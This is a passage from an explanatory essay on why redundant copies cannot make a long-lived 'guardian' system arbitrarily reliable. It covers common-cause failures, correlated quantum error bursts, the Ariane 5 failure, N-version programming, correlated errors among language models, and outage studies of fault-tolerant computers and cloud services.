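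He thinks the search for a number based on data is futile. Operator errors and attacks by insiders cause much of the serious damage and tend to hit several copies at once. Victims cover them up out of embarrassment, so the data needed for a good model don't exist. He expects any estimate made without those data to be too low.

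## Shared causes and the limit they set

Fires, floods, power cuts, design faults, operator errors and insider attacks can each hit several copies at once. The formulas for replacing failed copies leave all of these out.

In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam seal around some cables. The fire damaged cables that served several safety systems. Zio (2025) gives this well-known accident as an example of a common-cause failure and warns that a risk analysis will grossly underestimate the danger if it ignores such failures. He also describes cascading failures, in which several components share a load and the failure of one puts more strain on the rest.

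### The beta-factor model

As Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has led the development of methods for dealing with this. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. Let *q* be the chance that one copy fails in a given period, and let *b* (usually written β) be the share of those failures that come from shared causes. All *n* copies then fail in the same period with a probability of about

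bq + ((1 − b)q)^n

The term *bq* is the chance of a shared failure, and the rest is the chance that all the copies fail separately. Adding copies reduces only the chance of separate failures. The total can never fall below *bq*, so a system with many copies can be at most 1/*b* times as reliable as a single copy.

Suppose *q* is 0.001 per day, or about one failure per copy every three years, and the system replaces failed copies at the end of each day. If five copies fail independently, the chance of losing them all is 10⁻¹⁵ per day, or about 0.04% over the 365 billion days in a billion years. Now suppose one failure in a million has a shared cause (*b* = 10⁻⁶). The daily chance of total loss rises to 10⁻⁹, so you would expect about 365 total losses in a billion years. To keep the risk over that time to 1%, *b* has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

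| Share of failures with a shared cause (*b*) | Average time between total losses, five copies | Expected total losses in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 years | 18 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,700 years | 365,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 million years | 365 |
| 3 in 100 billion | 88 billion years | 0.01 |
| None | 2.7 trillion years | 0.0004 |

At the required value of *b*, shared failures occur at a rate of about 1 in 100 billion per year, which is the target hazard rate for the whole guardian. Copying can make separate failures negligible, but the combined rate of failures from all shared causes still has to meet that target.

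The model is too pessimistic in one way. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, explains that the model assumes a shared cause destroys every copy in the group. Other models allow for shocks that some copies survive. Suppose a shock comes every ten years and each copy has an independent 50% chance of failing in it. Five copies would all fail together about once in 320 years, but 34 copies would meet the guardian's target. Adding copies helps against shocks like this, so the hard limit comes from the events that no copy survives.

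It can also mislead people about the value of better hardware. If you replace your disks with ones that fail half as often, *bq* appears to halve. But the new disks don't make fires any rarer, so *b* roughly doubles and the limit stays where it was.

### Estimating the shared fraction

Engineers estimate *b* by counting failures where records exist. Suppose the records for pairs of pumps show that one pump failed alone 96 times and both failed together four times. That makes 104 pump failures, eight of which had a shared cause, so *b* is about 8%.

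Shared failures are rare, so a single plant seldom has enough of them to support a reliable estimate. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates for the US nuclear regulator, based on plant data collected through 2020. Analysts often start with a generic distribution and adjust it as they get data on a particular component. For new equipment, the international safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist of questions about a system's design and operation, and the total score gives engineers a value for *b*. The checklist is useful for comparing designs, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

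*Typical Common Cause?*, an article on industrial safety, uses a generic distribution from a US nuclear guideline for *b*, the share of a copy's failures that also hit every other copy. The distribution gives a 70% chance that *b* is below 5.2% and a 95% chance that it is below 18.1%. At 5.2%, a second copy makes the system about 19 times as reliable, and a third improves it by less than 2%. The guardian would need a *b* nearly two billion times smaller than 5.2%.

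Nobody could confirm such a small value by counting failures. Even if every recorded failure were separate, we would need about 100 billion of them to show with 95% confidence that *b* was low enough. At one failure per copy every 1,000 days, a million copies would need to run for about 300,000 years to produce that many.

### Quantum error correction

The clearest measurements of this limit come from quantum computers, which run billions of rounds of error correction in a few hours. Their basic unit is the qubit, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. An error can swap the 0 and 1 (a bit flip) or change the relation between the two parts of the combination (a phase error). No device can copy an unknown quantum state, so the computer spreads one encoded qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly measures whether neighbouring qubits agree.

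The quantum threshold theorem is the counterpart of von Neumann's result. If the error rate of the physical qubits is below a threshold, a computer with enough of them can run for as long as you like with as small a chance of error as you like. The threshold depends on the code and the types of error. For the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, the error rate of the encoded qubit is roughly proportional to (*p*/*p*ₜ)^((*d*+1)/2), where *p* is the physical error rate, *p*ₜ is the threshold and *d* is an odd number called the distance. A code of distance *d* can correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors, so at least (*d* + 1)/2 must occur together for correction to fail. Increasing the distance by two therefore divides the error rate by about *p*ₜ/*p*. Both the theorem and this formula assume that errors on different qubits are independent or only weakly correlated.

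Researchers use the simpler repetition code to look for rare correlated errors. It stores one bit in a row of qubits and checks whether neighbours agree. It corrects only one of the two types of error, so it can't protect a quantum computation, but it reaches far lower error rates than a surface code on the same chip.

Google Quantum AI (2022), in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit*, ran a distance-25 repetition code for 25 million cycles in total. The error rate stopped falling at 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle, largely because of one high-energy event, apparently a particle hitting the chip. The event affected only 0.15% of the runs, but excluding them reduced the error rate to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per cycle.

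When a particle hits a superconducting chip, its energy spreads through the silicon as vibrations. These break up the pairs of electrons that carry current without resistance, leaving excitations called quasiparticles. If quasiparticles cross the thin junctions inside the qubits, they drain the qubits' energy and cause errors all over the chip. On the older chips, such impacts happened about every ten seconds and could disrupt thousands of correction cycles. Google then added a barrier to quasiparticles by giving the two sides of each junction different electrical properties, a method called gap engineering.

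In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and Collaborators (2024) then ran a distance-29 repetition code on a chip with this protection for 20 billion cycles, or 5.5 hours. Between distances 5 and 11, the error rate fell by a factor of 8.4 for each increase of two in distance, as the theorem predicts. If that had continued, going from distance 15 to 29 would have cut the error rate by a factor of about three million. Instead, the error rate levelled off near 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. Six large bursts of errors, about one an hour, caused the failures at the highest distances. Each affected about 30 neighbouring qubits and faded over roughly 400 microseconds. The researchers didn't know the cause.

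### Tracing the bursts

In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause. They monitored 60 qubits on a gap-engineered chip for two hours and recorded 101 bursts, most of them small. Most of the errors were phase errors. The barrier kept most quasiparticles from crossing the junctions, but those nearby still lowered the qubits' frequencies by up to 3 megahertz for about a millisecond. Even a 1 megahertz shift turns a qubit's phase through a full circle in one correction cycle.

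The team then ran a repetition code on part of the chip while watching the qubits next to it for phase errors. Bursts of errors in the code coincided with bursts of phase errors in those qubits and lasted about as long. Kurilovich and colleagues conclude that radiation is a plausible explanation for the 10⁻¹⁰ floor.

They also changed the code's circuit, adding pulses that cancel slow changes in phase. This shortened the bursts from about a millisecond to about ten microseconds. The remaining errors came mainly from qubits losing energy right after an impact, while the quasiparticles were still energetic enough to get over the barrier. The pulses may not work for other codes, so the paper recommends changes to the hardware too. Some traps could draw quasiparticles away from the junctions, and others could absorb the vibrations before they spread.

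Later measurements support the radiation explanation. In *Characterization of Radiation-Induced Errors in Superconducting Qubits Protected with Various Gap-Engineering Strategies*, Pinckney, McJunkin and colleagues (2026) put a radioactive source about 3 centimetres from their chips, sending roughly 280 alpha particles an hour into each one. Even the gap-engineered qubits had bursts of errors. Protons and neutrons from cosmic rays can deposit similar amounts of energy, and such impacts should occur about once an hour, the same rate as Google's bursts. An earlier test of gap engineering lasted only 100 minutes, too short to clearly reveal bursts this infrequent.

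Besides radiation, cooling equipment can be a shared cause of errors. Binney, Pinckney and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits*, traced about 99% of the error events in one set-up to the refrigerator's cooler, whose vibrations probably caused them. These errors vanished when the team switched the cooler off, and they didn't appear when the same chip ran in a different refrigerator. The 99% figure may be unusually high because the chip hung from thin wires, which could have made it more sensitive to vibration. Gap engineering reduced the errors from radiation and also these errors, which it wasn't designed to address.

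Silicon quantum computers also have unexplained errors. *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* (2026) reports fluctuations in the error rate of a distance-5 repetition code that were absent from a distance-3 experiment. The researchers had picked the best qubits for the distance-3 code, so the fluctuations might come from particular qubits rather than from the code's size.

### When bursts defeat a code

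A burst that doesn't hit every qubit may still be dangerous if it raises the qubits' error rates above the threshold for a while. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (Sriram, O'Dea and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when each round of correction has a fixed chance of a raised error rate across the whole code.

Larger codes need more rounds, so they are likely to have longer runs of bad rounds. The longest run grows as the logarithm of the code's size, just as the longest run of heads grows when you toss a coin more times. Sriram and colleagues argue that most failures happen during this longest run.

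If the error rate in bad rounds isn't too far above the normal threshold, the repetition code's chance of failure still goes to zero as the code gets longer, but more slowly. With *L* qubits, it falls roughly as exp(−*cL*^(1−*z*)) instead of exp(−*cL*), where *c* is a constant and *z* lies between 0 and 1. If *z* is ½, the code has to be four times as long to get the improvement that doubling its length would otherwise bring. In simulations where a third of the rounds were bad, the code tolerated an error rate of about 20% in those rounds, twice its normal threshold.

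The toric code, a surface code whose opposite edges are joined, does much worse. Once the error rate in bad rounds exceeds the normal threshold, the code has no threshold, so making it larger no longer drives the chance of failure to zero, however rare errors are in the good rounds. This is because a chain of errors that causes failure can form in far more ways across a surface than along a line.

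The result depends on bursts of bad rounds having no maximum length. If every burst ends within a fixed time, even the toric code can tolerate error rates slightly above the threshold during bursts, as long as its ordinary error rate is low enough. Shortening bursts can therefore matter as much as preventing them. A guardian has a similar problem with disasters that strike before it has recovered from the last one, because the longest run of bad years it has to survive grows with its time in service.

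### Removing shared causes one at a time

Engineers can reply that shared causes are ordinary technical problems that they can find and fix one by one. Google's experiments are good evidence for this. In about two years, the error floor fell from around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle, and the leading suspected cause of the remaining errors already has several possible remedies.

Google's qubits sit about a millimetre apart on the same piece of silicon, while a guardian's copies could be on different continents or planets, so the 10⁻¹⁰ floor can't be used to estimate the guardian's own hazard rate. But distance only helps if it blocks the route by which damage spreads. In *Characterizing Quantum Error Correction Performance of Radiation-induced Errors*, Baity, Nayak and colleagues (2026) simulated a particle hitting a 17-qubit surface code. The impact almost immediately made the stored value no better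 than a coin flip. Moving the qubits further apart made little difference unless the chip also had a copper layer on its back, which weakened the vibrations before they reached distant qubits. Similarly, putting data centres on different continents protects them from fire but not from a faulty software update sent to all of them.

If a shared cause can't be removed, the system may be able to detect it and adapt. *Iterative Decoding of Stabilizer Codes under Radiation-Induced Correlated Noise* (Nayak, Baity and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the strength of a radiation burst from the pattern of errors and uses that estimate to correct them. In one simulation, a decoder that ignored the burst failed about 24% of the time, while one with perfect information about it failed about 9% of the time. The method can close much of that gap, but the risk of failure is substantial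 even with perfect information.

Detection can also do harm through false alarms. In *Circuit-aware protection against burst errors in lattice surgery*, Kim (2026) estimated that false alarms would outweigh the benefits of one such decoder unless bursts hit more than about 4.3% of operations. Real impacts are far rarer than that, although the estimate is very uncertain.

The harder problem for the reply is that engineers could see each floor only after they had lowered the one above it. Hourly bursts of errors were easy to miss while impacts were disrupting the chip every ten seconds, and gap engineering then exposed them.

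Suppose each further round of repairs makes the worst remaining cause 360 times rarer. Six more rounds would reduce it to about once in 250 billion years, which is rare enough for the guardian. But the average wait for the next cause to appear would be 15 years after two rounds and 5,300 years after three. Running many machines side by side would shorten the wait for causes that strike one machine at a time, but not for a cause that strikes them all together.

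Engineers can speed up the search by producing a suspected cause on purpose. In an hour, Pinckney and colleagues' radioactive source hit their chips as often as cosmic rays would have in about 12 days. This works only for causes that someone has already thought of. For the others, engineers have little to go on except the system's record. If a guardian ran for 10,000 years without losing all its copies, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that its yearly risk of total loss had been below about 1 in 3,300, which is 30 million times the target.

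## Identical copies and design faults

A design fault is a mistake in the specification, program or hardware design, and every copy made from that design contains it. Exact copies given the same input therefore make the same error, so a vote among them can't reveal it. In the beta-factor model, design faults belong to the share of failures that extra copies can't reduce.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The rocket had two inertial reference systems to track its position and orientation, an active one and a backup with the same software. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the board's findings, reports that both failed simultaneously.

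The software came from the earlier Ariane 4, and its designers had left some variables unprotected because their values would stay small on Ariane 4's trajectory. On Ariane 5's trajectory, one of them grew too large for the 16-bit format the program was converting it to. The unit treated this as an error and shut down. The backup ran the same program on the same motion data, so it shut down too. According to doc.surf's *Ariane flight V88*, the active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern that the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

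Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the backup is probably healthy, but it is a terrible response to a design fault, which identical units share. A third identical unit would have shut down as well. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes three measures that don't involve adding a copy: switching off the units' alignment function straight after lift-off, testing the complete system with realistic data, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available estimate.

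### Separately written versions

The usual proposal for handling design faults is multi-version programming, also called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If the programs failed independently, voting would work as well against design faults as it does against random hardware errors.

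Engineers have used simpler versions of this idea. The Airbus A310 has two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their results differ too much. In a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs disagree. Two versions are enough in these cases because the system has a safe fallback. A guardian deciding whether to shut down a laboratory has no such fallback, since acting and waiting could both be disastrous.

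*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

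Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so these joint failures weren't limited to students who had taken the same classes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

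Voting still helped. The counts of joint failures imply that a majority of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for the average single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, a majority would have failed on about one input per million, a 640-fold improvement.

### The dispute and later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote them as calling the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. The critics preferred their own experiment, with six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance, only one pair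 was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many joint failures in their experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. They found no evidence that the six-language experiment had tested for independence. They also argued that its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs could differ little.

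*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the best evidence for the critics' side, a later NASA-led experiment. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using methods close to those the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. By Knight and Leveson's account, the programs ran on 921,000 inputs, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 30.

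In an earlier experiment by Kelly with 18 programs, voting helped little. Single programs failed on 27% of inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on 20%. However, the experiment used only 100 inputs, which may have been deliberately difficult.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures weren't independent in the problem they studied, and their figures show that multi-version programming still had some use. But their result undermines any calculation that multiplies the failure rates of separate versions. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

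### Why separate programmers fail together

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that programs written by separate teams should be expected to fail on the same inputs, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program fails on input *x*, if you pick the program at random from all those that teams might have written. The average failure rate of a program is then the average of θ over all inputs, which we can write as E[θ]. Now pick two programs separately and give both the same random input:

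1. For any particular input *x*, the two choices are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. Averaging over all inputs gives a joint failure rate of E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², by definition. Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts. If one program has failed, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

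In 1989, Littlewood and Miller pointed out that the teams don't have to use the same method. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the same steps give

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, two programs do *better* than independence.

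For example, suppose a system receives only two inputs, X and Y, equally often. Programs written with method A fail on X with probability 1.9% and on Y with probability 0.1%. For method B, these probabilities are reversed. Every program therefore has an average failure rate of 1%.

| Pair of programs | Both fail on X | Both fail on Y | Both fail on a random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use method A | 361 per million | 1 per million | 181 per million |
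| One uses A, the other B | 19 per million | 19 per million | 19 per million |
| Prediction if failures are independent | – | – | 100 per million |

Deliberate diversity is almost ten times as good as ordinary separate development here. But the example depends on A and B having opposite weaknesses, and designers rarely know such weaknesses in advance. If the specification is wrong about an input, every program that follows it will fail on that input, whichever method is chosen.

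The reliability of majority voting also depends on the difficulty of the input. With many versions, the vote is almost always right on inputs where θ(*x*), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*, is below one half, and almost always wrong where it is above. Adding versions therefore makes the vote more likely to be wrong on the hardest inputs.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

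Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that AI writes code cheaply. A guardian could go further and have different AI models vote on its judgments. The best evidence on how this might work comes from language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text.

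*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer will attract almost any model. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

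Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern when they asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among five weaker models, the correlation was only 0.20.

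Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the three strong models, that is 1.4. However many judges like these you add, the figure can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

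*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers strayed from the correct ones on 62 tasks. The errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of just 0.12, while the correlation among a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found, but it rests on a single pair of strong models and far fewer questions. Stronger models seem to make more similar errors in many cases, but not all.

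Other figures probably exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But even perfectly reasoned forecasts would have highly correlated errors, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often rejected the correct answer.

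Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

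### A million steps without an error

The most impressive success for voting is reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would have spoiled the run.

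The researchers gave every move to a fresh call of the same small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p*, all wrong answers are the same, and errors are independent. The vote then chooses the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing all *s* steps correctly is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. If a single answer is wrong once in 1,000 times, a million steps would produce about 1,000 mistakes without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

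The cost is roughly

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

where *c* is the cost of one answer. The necessary lead *k* grows only as the logarithm of *s*, so the total cost grows as *s* log *s*, much like the logarithmic price of von Neumann's circuits. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the million-step puzzle needs about three million answers. A billion steps would need a lead of four. Even the 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations that von Neumann's 2,500-tube machine would perform in a billion years would need a lead of only ten.

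Splitting the task into single moves was essential to keeping the cost down. If each call had to produce *m* moves, its vote would count only if every move was right, and the cost would grow exponentially with *m*.

Copies of one model can correct each other's mistakes because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Most of the errors here were random slips, which voting removes very well. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice.

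A few moves were much harder than the rest, for no obvious reason. On one, the model sometimes read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. That move took 18 votes to settle, which would practically never happen if every vote had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The right answer won, but if the model had misread the list more often than not, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

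The system also threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without the filter, such moves were much more common than they would have been if the votes' errors were independent.

The puzzle suited voting unusually well. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry out instructions. A few short lists described everything it needed to know. Every move had one right answer, so the system could compare votes exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that planning and coming up with ideas are harder to handle this way.

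Voting among copies is less useful when the model has a consistent misconception. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics share systematic mistakes. Telling the copies to use different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, didn't eliminate these shared mistakes.

### What would have to differ between a guardian's copies

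A vote catches a faulty judgment only if most of the voters get that case right. Suppose a guardian's five models vote on whether a laboratory is making a dangerous virus. If they have all learned from the same papers that this family of viruses can't spread between people, all five will clear the laboratory. Running them on different hardware or in different countries won't change that.

For Littlewood and Miller's deliberate diversity, the voters would need different evidence and different ways of reasoning about it. One could judge the virus from published research, another could simulate how its proteins bind to human cells, and a third could ignore the biology and look at what the laboratory is buying. Each could be wrong, but they are less likely than identical copies to be wrong about the same laboratory.

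Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's own. The correlation between strong and weak models was only 0.07, but voters also need to be accurate. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, yet the mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three best models' vote.

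In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models will fail together. They compressed two models' texts together to measure how much the texts have in common, after adjusting for character frequency. Across 38 models, the least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance predicts, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs. The researchers didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves the result of a vote.

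To meet its target hazard rate, a guardian that makes one critical judgment a year needs voters diverse enough that no more than about 1 in 100 billion cases fool most of them.

Goals are even harder to diversify. If every voter has the same goal specification, the vote can't reveal a mistake in it. If their specifications differ, they may disagree because they have different goals, and there is no particular reason to think the majority is right.

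Diversity also conflicts with the way a guardian repairs itself. The schemes for replacing failed copies assume that any surviving copy can be the template for a new one. If the guardian replaced a failed voter with a copy of a different one, it would have the same number of voters but one fewer design, and after enough repairs they could all be identical. To avoid this, it would have to keep separate spares of every design. Five designs with five copies of each would require 25 systems instead of five. The guardian would also have to stop the designs from becoming more alike as they learn from each other or receive the same updates.

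## What brings down fault-tolerant computers in service

Since the 1970s, companies have sold computers that keep running when any single part breaks. Records of their outages show what still stops a computer once hardware failure is largely solved.

Tandem Computers' NonStop systems were among the best-known fault-tolerant computers. Each important part had a partner that could take over within seconds. Engineers tried to make every module "fail-fast", meaning it either works properly or stops. A stopped module can't give a wrong answer, so the system doesn't need a vote to decide which of two copies is right. This is a large part of why Tandem needed only two of each part, while von Neumann's machines needed bundles of thousands of lines.

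### Jim Gray's studies of Tandem

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray analysed seven months of failures reported by customers of Tandem, his employer. The sample covered more than 2,000 systems and over 1,300 years of combined running time. From the 166 reported failures, Gray calculated an average of one per system every 7.8 years, whereas conventional systems of the time failed every week or two.

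About a third of the failures were recurring problems in new products. Gray excluded these, along with failures of disks that had no partner. That left 107 failures, an average of one per system every 11 years or more.

| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between such failures |
|---|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance 25%, operations 9%, configuration 8%) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software (Tandem's 21%, customers' own 4%) | 25% | 50 years |
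| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment, such as power and communications | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | – |

The rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

Gray estimated that the sample contained about 50,000 hardware faults, and because the hardware was paired, fewer than one in a thousand of them interrupted service. Further copies could have added little, since even perfect hardware would have raised Tandem's average time between failures from 11 years to only about 13.

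Gray thought that customers reported only about half of all failures to Tandem, so the true time between failures was probably about half the reported figure. Customers reported nearly all the failures that were Tandem's fault, but fewer of those caused by power cuts or by their own staff. Operators who crash a system are unlikely to tell the manufacturer. Gray also guessed that customers reported only 30% of the failures in their own programs, which would raise software's share to about 30%.

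The maintenance figure is uncertain too. If a system failed while someone was working on it, Gray attributed the failure to maintenance, usually on circumstantial evidence. Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025) relabels the administration category as human error, which makes it sound more certain than it was.

A second copy of the same program can recover from many software faults, provided the program detects them, because even identical programs rarely run in exactly the same circumstances. Gray conjectured that most bugs left in well-tested software are "Heisenbugs", which disappear on a second try because they depend on something like unlucky timing or a temporary shortage of storage. Tandem's programs ran in pairs, so when one detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. In the error logs of one such program on several dozen systems, the retry failed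 for only one of 132 software faults. A second copy did not help Ariane 5, because the same motion data reliably crashed both units.

Gray also faced a dilemma about updates. New products caused a third of all outages and maintenance caused many of the rest, so the safest policy seemed to be to install proven equipment and leave it alone. But another Tandem study found that many outages came from known bugs that already had fixes. Most sites chose to delay installing fixes because they considered changes too risky.

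Five years later, Gray (1990) found in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* that software now accounted for 62% of reported outages and system operations for 15%. Hardware faults and hardware maintenance were no longer major sources of failure, and Gray thought this was true even after allowing for under-reporting.

The rise in software's share of failures from 25% to 62% doesn't necessarily mean that Tandem's software got worse. The share would have risen that much with no increase in software failures if all other kinds had fallen by about 80%.

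### Internet services and the cloud

In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson studied three large, anonymized services: an internet portal, a global content host and a service used mostly for reading data. They read the operators' notes on each problem because the forms the operators had filled in were often wrong. The main sample contained 117 failures that users could have noticed, from periods of three to seven months.

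Operator error was the leading cause of failure at the portal and the content host. Oppenheimer and colleagues called the shares there strikingly similar to Gray's 1985 figures of 42% for administration and 25% for software. At the third service, network problems caused 76% of failures. Most of the operator errors that led to service failures were configuration mistakes, and most happened during ordinary changes such as adding machines or installing new software.

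The study's most useful result for the billion-year argument is that redundancy hid most hardware and software problems but was much worse at hiding operator errors, which were less common. At the portal, 296 component failures caused only 40 service failures, and at the content host, 205 caused 56. Extra servers don't help if they all read the same bad setting, and Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest that operator errors were harder to hide because operators tend to work on files that control all or much of the service.

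They also asked what would have helped with 40 of the portal's failures. Better testing of the live system would have prevented or reduced 26 of them, and more redundancy would have helped with nine. The portal already had quite a lot of redundancy, so the second figure estimates only the benefit of adding more.

During the study, one of the services lost its whole database of past problems. The database was supposed to have a main copy, a mirror on a second machine and regular tape backups. The tape backup hadn't run for a year and a half because of a configuration problem, which staff considered a low priority because they had the mirror. Then the disk with the main copy failed. Later that evening, before anyone had noticed, an operator wiped and reinstalled the machine that held the mirror. The system had masked its faults, so the operator didn't know that the mirror was the only copy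 left.

By the next decade, many services ran on shared cloud infrastructure. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 news stories and public reports to study 597 unplanned outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook and Amazon's cloud. For 355 of the outages, no cause was public. Among the known causes, upgrades made up 16%, network problems 15%, bugs 15%, configuration 10% and human error only 4%.

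These are percentages of all the causes that Gunawi and colleagues recorded, not of outages, because an outage could have several causes. Upgrades contributed to 54 of the 242 outages with a known cause, or 22%.

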